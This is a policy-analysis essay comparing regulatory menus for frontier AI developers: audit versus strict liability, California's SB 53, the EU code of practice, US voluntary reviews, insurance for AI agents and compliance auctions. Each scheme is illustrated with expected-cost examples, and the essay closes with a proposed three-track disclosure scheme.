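In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that regulators can't see a company's costs, motives or daily conduct, and that companies take advantage of this. He also thinks current rules can backfire. He considers hiring algorithms more meritocratic than human judgement alone, but companies he works with have dropped them because of the legal exposure.

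According to a summary on the blog aritang, Fryer would let AI companies choose between two tracks:

- Track A offers lighter rules to a company that is fully transparent with a certified auditor.
- Track B requires no transparency but imposes *strict liability*, which means that the company pays for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful.

Fryer expects safe companies to choose the audit and risky ones to choose liability. They would do so, for example, under the following assumptions. A release is worth $100 million, which the company loses if the auditor flags the system as dangerous. The auditor detects 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Complying with track A costs $5 million, while legal and insurance costs on track B are $8 million. A dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing $400 million in damage, and a safe one has a 1% chance.

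| | Expected cost of track A | Expected cost of track B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system | 5 + 0.6 × 100 = 65 | 8 + 0.1 × 400 = **48** |
| Safe system | 5 + 0.05 × 100 = **10** | 8 + 0.01 × 400 = 12 |

The risky company chooses liability because an auditor would probably find the danger, while the harm may never happen. In this example, liability costs the risky company 36 more than the safe one, and the menu separates them only because the audit costs the risky company 55 more. If the possible damage were 4,000 instead of 400, liability (track B) would cost the risky company 408, and both companies would choose the audit. The auditor would then examine every system, but the companies' choices would no longer show which one is risky.

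A weak audit has the same effect. If the auditor catches only 10% of dangerous systems, track A costs the risky company 15, so it chooses the audit and probably gets the lighter rules. In this example, the auditor has to catch at least 43% of dangerous systems to prevent this. Certification may not guarantee that, since AI auditing is a very new profession. California's governor's office describes the state's new audit standards as the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026).

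Limited assets push companies toward liability (track B) instead. If neither company can pay more than 100 in damages, track B costs the risky company 18 and the safe one 9. Both then choose it, so nobody inspects either system, and victims of a serious accident would receive at most a quarter of their losses.

This menu works surprisingly well for companies that are unsure of their own risk. With the original numbers, a company chooses the audit if it thinks its system has less than about an 11% chance of being dangerous. If the system is dangerous, the auditor still has a 60% chance of finding the danger. The menu works less well for a company that knows its system can do dangerous things but doubts that anyone will be harmed. That company expects to pay little in liability on track B, so it chooses that track and releases the system. Guerreiro and colleagues found the same weakness in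 taxes on harm.

Track B poses a larger problem for an overseer that wants capability reports, because it hides the systems the overseer most needs to understand. The overseer learns that a company would rather face unlimited liability than let an auditor in, but must then leave that company alone. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that a worried government might step in anyway. If companies expect officials to investigate anyone who chooses track B, they will find it much less appealing.

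*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a similar proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, which would let developers opt in to yearly audits by a licensed private body. Certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. A lenient certifier could attract the wrong developers, because those with the most to fear from such lawsuits would gain the most from certification.

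### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 requires large developers to produce three kinds of document that bear on capabilities. The first is a public framework, which must define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The second is a transparency report on each new frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that this report must give the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose any role that outside evaluators played.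 A system card with the same information is enough. The third is a summary, normally sent to the state every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential, so a developer can be candid in them without informing its competitors.

The law bans "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that avoided obvious tests might have trouble showing that its optimism was reasonable. But developers largely choose their own tests and thresholds, so they have a lot of influence over what looks reasonable.

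California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments to the bill cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Even $10 million is well below the $30 million cost of safeguards in the two-track example.

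SB 53 offers no menu of contracts. It has a lighter reporting requirement for frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, but the state can look up a developer's revenue. Developers' main choice is what to write in their frameworks, which then bind them. This choice could be informative, since a developer that knows its models are safe could promise strict limits with little risk of breaking them. But the law doesn't reward stricter promises, and a vague framework is harder to violate. So developers have reason to be vague whether their systems are safe or dangerous, unless customers or staff reward them for being specific.

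Later signals are also weak. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the summary of the enacted law includes no such requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, who could be valuable because they may know what the company's managers knew, but they can't report a capability that nobody at the company has discovered.

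Ziosi and co-authors see SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation. That is a reasonable defence of the law, but until the state has that capacity, it mostly learns what developers choose to report.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives developers a more formal choice. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Until official technical standards are ready, they have two main ways to show that they are doing so. They can sign the EU's code of practice and follow its detailed commitments, or persuade the European Commission that another approach is adequate.

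| | Signing the code | Showing compliance another way |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties under the Act | The same | The same |
| Main advantage | More certainty about what the Commission will accept | Freedom to use other methods |
| Main cost | Detailed commitments on testing, security and reporting | A heavier burden of explanation, and probably more requests for information |

A developer with something to hide might dislike both options, because signing the code requires more disclosure in advance and refusing to sign invites questions. It is therefore hard to predict whether having a dangerous system would make a developer more or less likely to sign.

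Companies' choices about signing the code do not seem to track how dangerous their models are. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, although they were building some of the world's most capable models. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Each company's decision also covered all its models, including ones it had not yet built, so a regulator can't tell from a 2025 signature whether a model trained in 2026 is above a danger threshold.

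Signatories to the code face a more informative choice later. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this for a model that is similarly safe or safer than one they have already assessed. A developer that wants to avoid outside evaluators therefore has a reason to argue that its new model is no more dangerous than its old one. The two-track menu works the opposite way, because a developer that declares its system "below" must accept a test.

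The Commission can check such an argument because it has had the power to evaluate models itself since August 2026. It can also restrict a model's access to the market or impose fines, though even the largest fine may cost a developer less than a long delay.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and these reports could provide another later signal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the scope of this duty is unclear. It notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and suggests that this uncertainty may be partly why. An overseer can't infer much from the absence of a report if the developer may not have been required to file one.

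### The US voluntary framework

Developers can formally refuse the US government's voluntary pre-release reviews. The government has not published the terms of the review framework, so developers can't look up what they would gain by joining or lose by refusing.

The wide release of GPT-5.6 after government testing suggests that taking part in such testing may reassure officials. But a developer that takes part can still face a sudden restriction, since the government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 even after helping to test its safeguards.

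Suppose a developer loses 5 units of value from the delays of a review and 100 from a restriction. If developers refuse review, officials know little about their systems, so they restrict 10% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. After a review, they restrict 2% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones.

| | Expected cost of joining | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe system | 5 + 2 = **7** | 10 |
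| Dangerous system | 5 + 40 = 45 | **20** |

At first, only developers with dangerous systems refuse to join, so the framework seems to work well as a menu. But officials would soon notice this pattern. If they began to restrict 90% of the systems whose developers refused, developers would lose 90 on average by refusing, and all of them would join. The framework would then be voluntary in name only, and officials would learn about a system from their tests rather than from the developer's decision to take part.

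Losing access to the market is a heavier penalty than anything in SB 53, but in the Fable episode the government did not impose it for a false report. If a developer risks the same restriction whether it discloses a danger or hides it, even a very large penalty does little to encourage honesty.

### Insurance that depends on the declared model

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes a menu for companies that use AI agents, for instance to give customers refunds. The company declares which kind of model it uses. The insurer then charges a toll for each risky action, with higher tolls and more cautious default settings for less reliable models. Later, the insurer compares the agent's actual record with the record it would expect from the declared model, and charges a penalty if they don't match.

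As in the two-track example, the lowest workable penalty is the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. If several kinds of operator might make the same false declaration, the penalty must be at least the highest of their ratios. In Chen's example, an AI agent issues $1,000 in refunds. The toll is 50% for a reliable model and 70% for an unreliable one, so an operator with an unreliable model saves $200 by lying. If the insurer detects 30% of such lies, the penalty must be at least $200 / 0.3, or about $667. If it can never detect the lie, no finite penalty is enough. The insurer must then improve its checks, remove the option from the menu or accept some dishonesty.

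A discount on the upfront premium for reliable models makes lying more attractive. If the discount is worth another $60, the gain from lying rises to $260 and the minimum penalty to about $867.

Chen assumes that the insurer never penalizes an honest operator by mistake, so the penalty has no upper limit. If the insurer wrongly penalized 5% of operators with reliable models, false alarms would limit the penalty to $200 / 0.05 = $4,000, just as they limit it in the two-track example.

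The contract must also account for AI agents that fail to act. In one of Chen's test runs, about 36% of Kimi-K2.5's instructions were malformed, so the software could not carry them out. An insurer that counted these failures as harmless would reward operators for using a broken model. In one of Chen's calculations, the operator loses about 5,782 per step with a reliable model, mostly because of tolls, but only 500 with a model whose instructions always fail. A fee of about 5,282 per failure removes the broken model's advantage. Capability tests have a similar problem, which is why OpenAI also reports scores that count refusals as successes.

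Operators could also avoid tolls by splitting their activity. If the first $100 of refunds in each account is free, an operator can divide $1,000 among ten accounts and pay nothing. Chen's contract combines all accounts under common control and charges the full $500. An AI overseer might need a similar rule for developers that divide dangerous skills among several products.

Chen's menu does better than the laws on all four questions, but it addresses an easier problem. An operator normally knows which model it is using, and an AI agent that handles thousands of refunds soon builds up a track record. A developer may not know whether its system could help make a pathogen, and it would be dangerous to wait for a record of attacks to find out. Chen also warns that the AI agent may still be unsafe even if operators can't game the contract.

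### An auction for compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes making developers compete on safety. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and announces an extra reward, such as a tax credit or a faster release. Developers choose how much to spend on making their models compliant and then submit them. The regulator rejects models below the minimum, pairs the rest at random and gives the reward to the more compliant model in each pair. Both models in a pair can go on sale.

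This is an *all-pay auction*, since every developer bears the cost of its compliance work whether or not it wins. Under an ordinary minimum standard, developers would spend just enough to pass. Under the auction, they spend more if they value the reward more. For example, suppose the minimum costs 30 and developers' valuations of the reward are spread evenly between 0 and 40. A developer that values it at *v* should spend

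30 + *v*² / 80.

That comes to 35 for a developer that values the reward at 20, and 50 for one that values it at 40. Bornstein and colleagues calculate that their auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with a minimum standard. These figures depend on their assumptions about how much developers value release and the reward. The researchers did not test the auction on real companies.

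Developers have a real choice here, but it reveals only how much they value the reward. The regulator measures each model's compliance itself, using data similar to the developer's. If it could reliably measure dangerous capabilities itself, it would hardly need the developer's report.

The auction could make matters worse when the measurement is poor. If a model looks more compliant because testers find fewer dangerous abilities in it, the auction rewards the developer that hides them best. It is better suited to qualities that are hard for developers to fake. With only three or four frontier developers, they might also agree to do the minimum and save their money.

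### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Real choice? | Different choices by type? | Later signal? | Large enough consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fryer's two tracks | Yes | Yes, if audits are good and companies can pay for harm | An audit on one track, actual harm on the other | Not for harm beyond a company's assets |
| SB 53 | Only over the wording of a framework | Unlikely, because vagueness suits everyone | Incidents and whistleblowers, but no routine check | No |
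| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but one decision covers the whole company | No clear sign of it | Commission evaluations and incident reports | Yes for cheap safeguards, doubtful for long delays |
| US voluntary framework | On paper | Not once officials treat refusal as a warning | Government testing | Yes, but honest developers may suffer them too |
| Chen's insurance | Yes | Yes, if the insurer can detect lies | The AI agent's record | Yes for routine losses |
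| Auction | Yes, over how much to spend | By how much they value the reward | The regulator's test, before release | Rejection is costly, but only if the test works |

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act are missing from the table because they mainly concern who checks developers' claims.

### A sketch of a better menu

An overseer could combine parts of these schemes into a menu with three tracks. Each declaration would cover one version of one model and one capability that outside testers can measure.

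- A developer that declares its system "above" the threshold buys safeguards for 30 and helps testers demonstrate the capability. It receives 10 if they succeed.
- A developer that declares it "below" releases it with lighter safeguards and pays a deposit. If testers later find the capability, it loses the deposit of 100 and must buy the safeguards as well.
- A developer that is unsure starts with a limited release, which costs 10 in lost sales. It buys safeguards if the trial reveals a danger.

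Suppose the testers confirm 95% of dangerous systems when the developer helps and 50% when it does not, and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. Suppose also that the limited release always reveals whether a system is dangerous. The developer's expected costs are then as follows.

| Developer's estimate of the chance of danger | "Above" | Limited release | "Below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.5 | 10 | **6.5** |
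| 30% | 26.8 | **19** | 24 |
| 100% | **20.5** | 40 | 65 |

Developers that put the chance of danger between about 12% and 50% choose the limited release. The overseer should offer the limited release only for models that the developer can withdraw, and should require everyone to choose a track before releasing a model. The overseer should also choose and pay the testers itself, and give them full access to the model.

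The reward for reporting a danger makes the menu less dependent on good tests. With the reward, testers would need to catch at least 16% of hidden dangers for developers to report dangerous systems, rather than 23%. If the testers caught only 10%, the overseer could raise the reward to about 18 and still get honest reports from developers that knew their systems were dangerous. But almost every developer with doubts would then declare "below", and no developer would choose the limited release.

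The menu also works only if the deposit is large enough to deter developers from hiding a danger. In the earlier example, a one-month delay costs an honest developer $830 million in sales. A developer that hid the danger would then have to lose about $1.7 billion if testers found it.

Some of what the menu needs already exists. California requires developers to define thresholds and protects whistleblowers, the US government gets early access to some models, and the European Commission can test models and restrict their sale. But none of these governments offers developers a reward for reporting a danger or asks them to put down a deposit when they declare a model safe.
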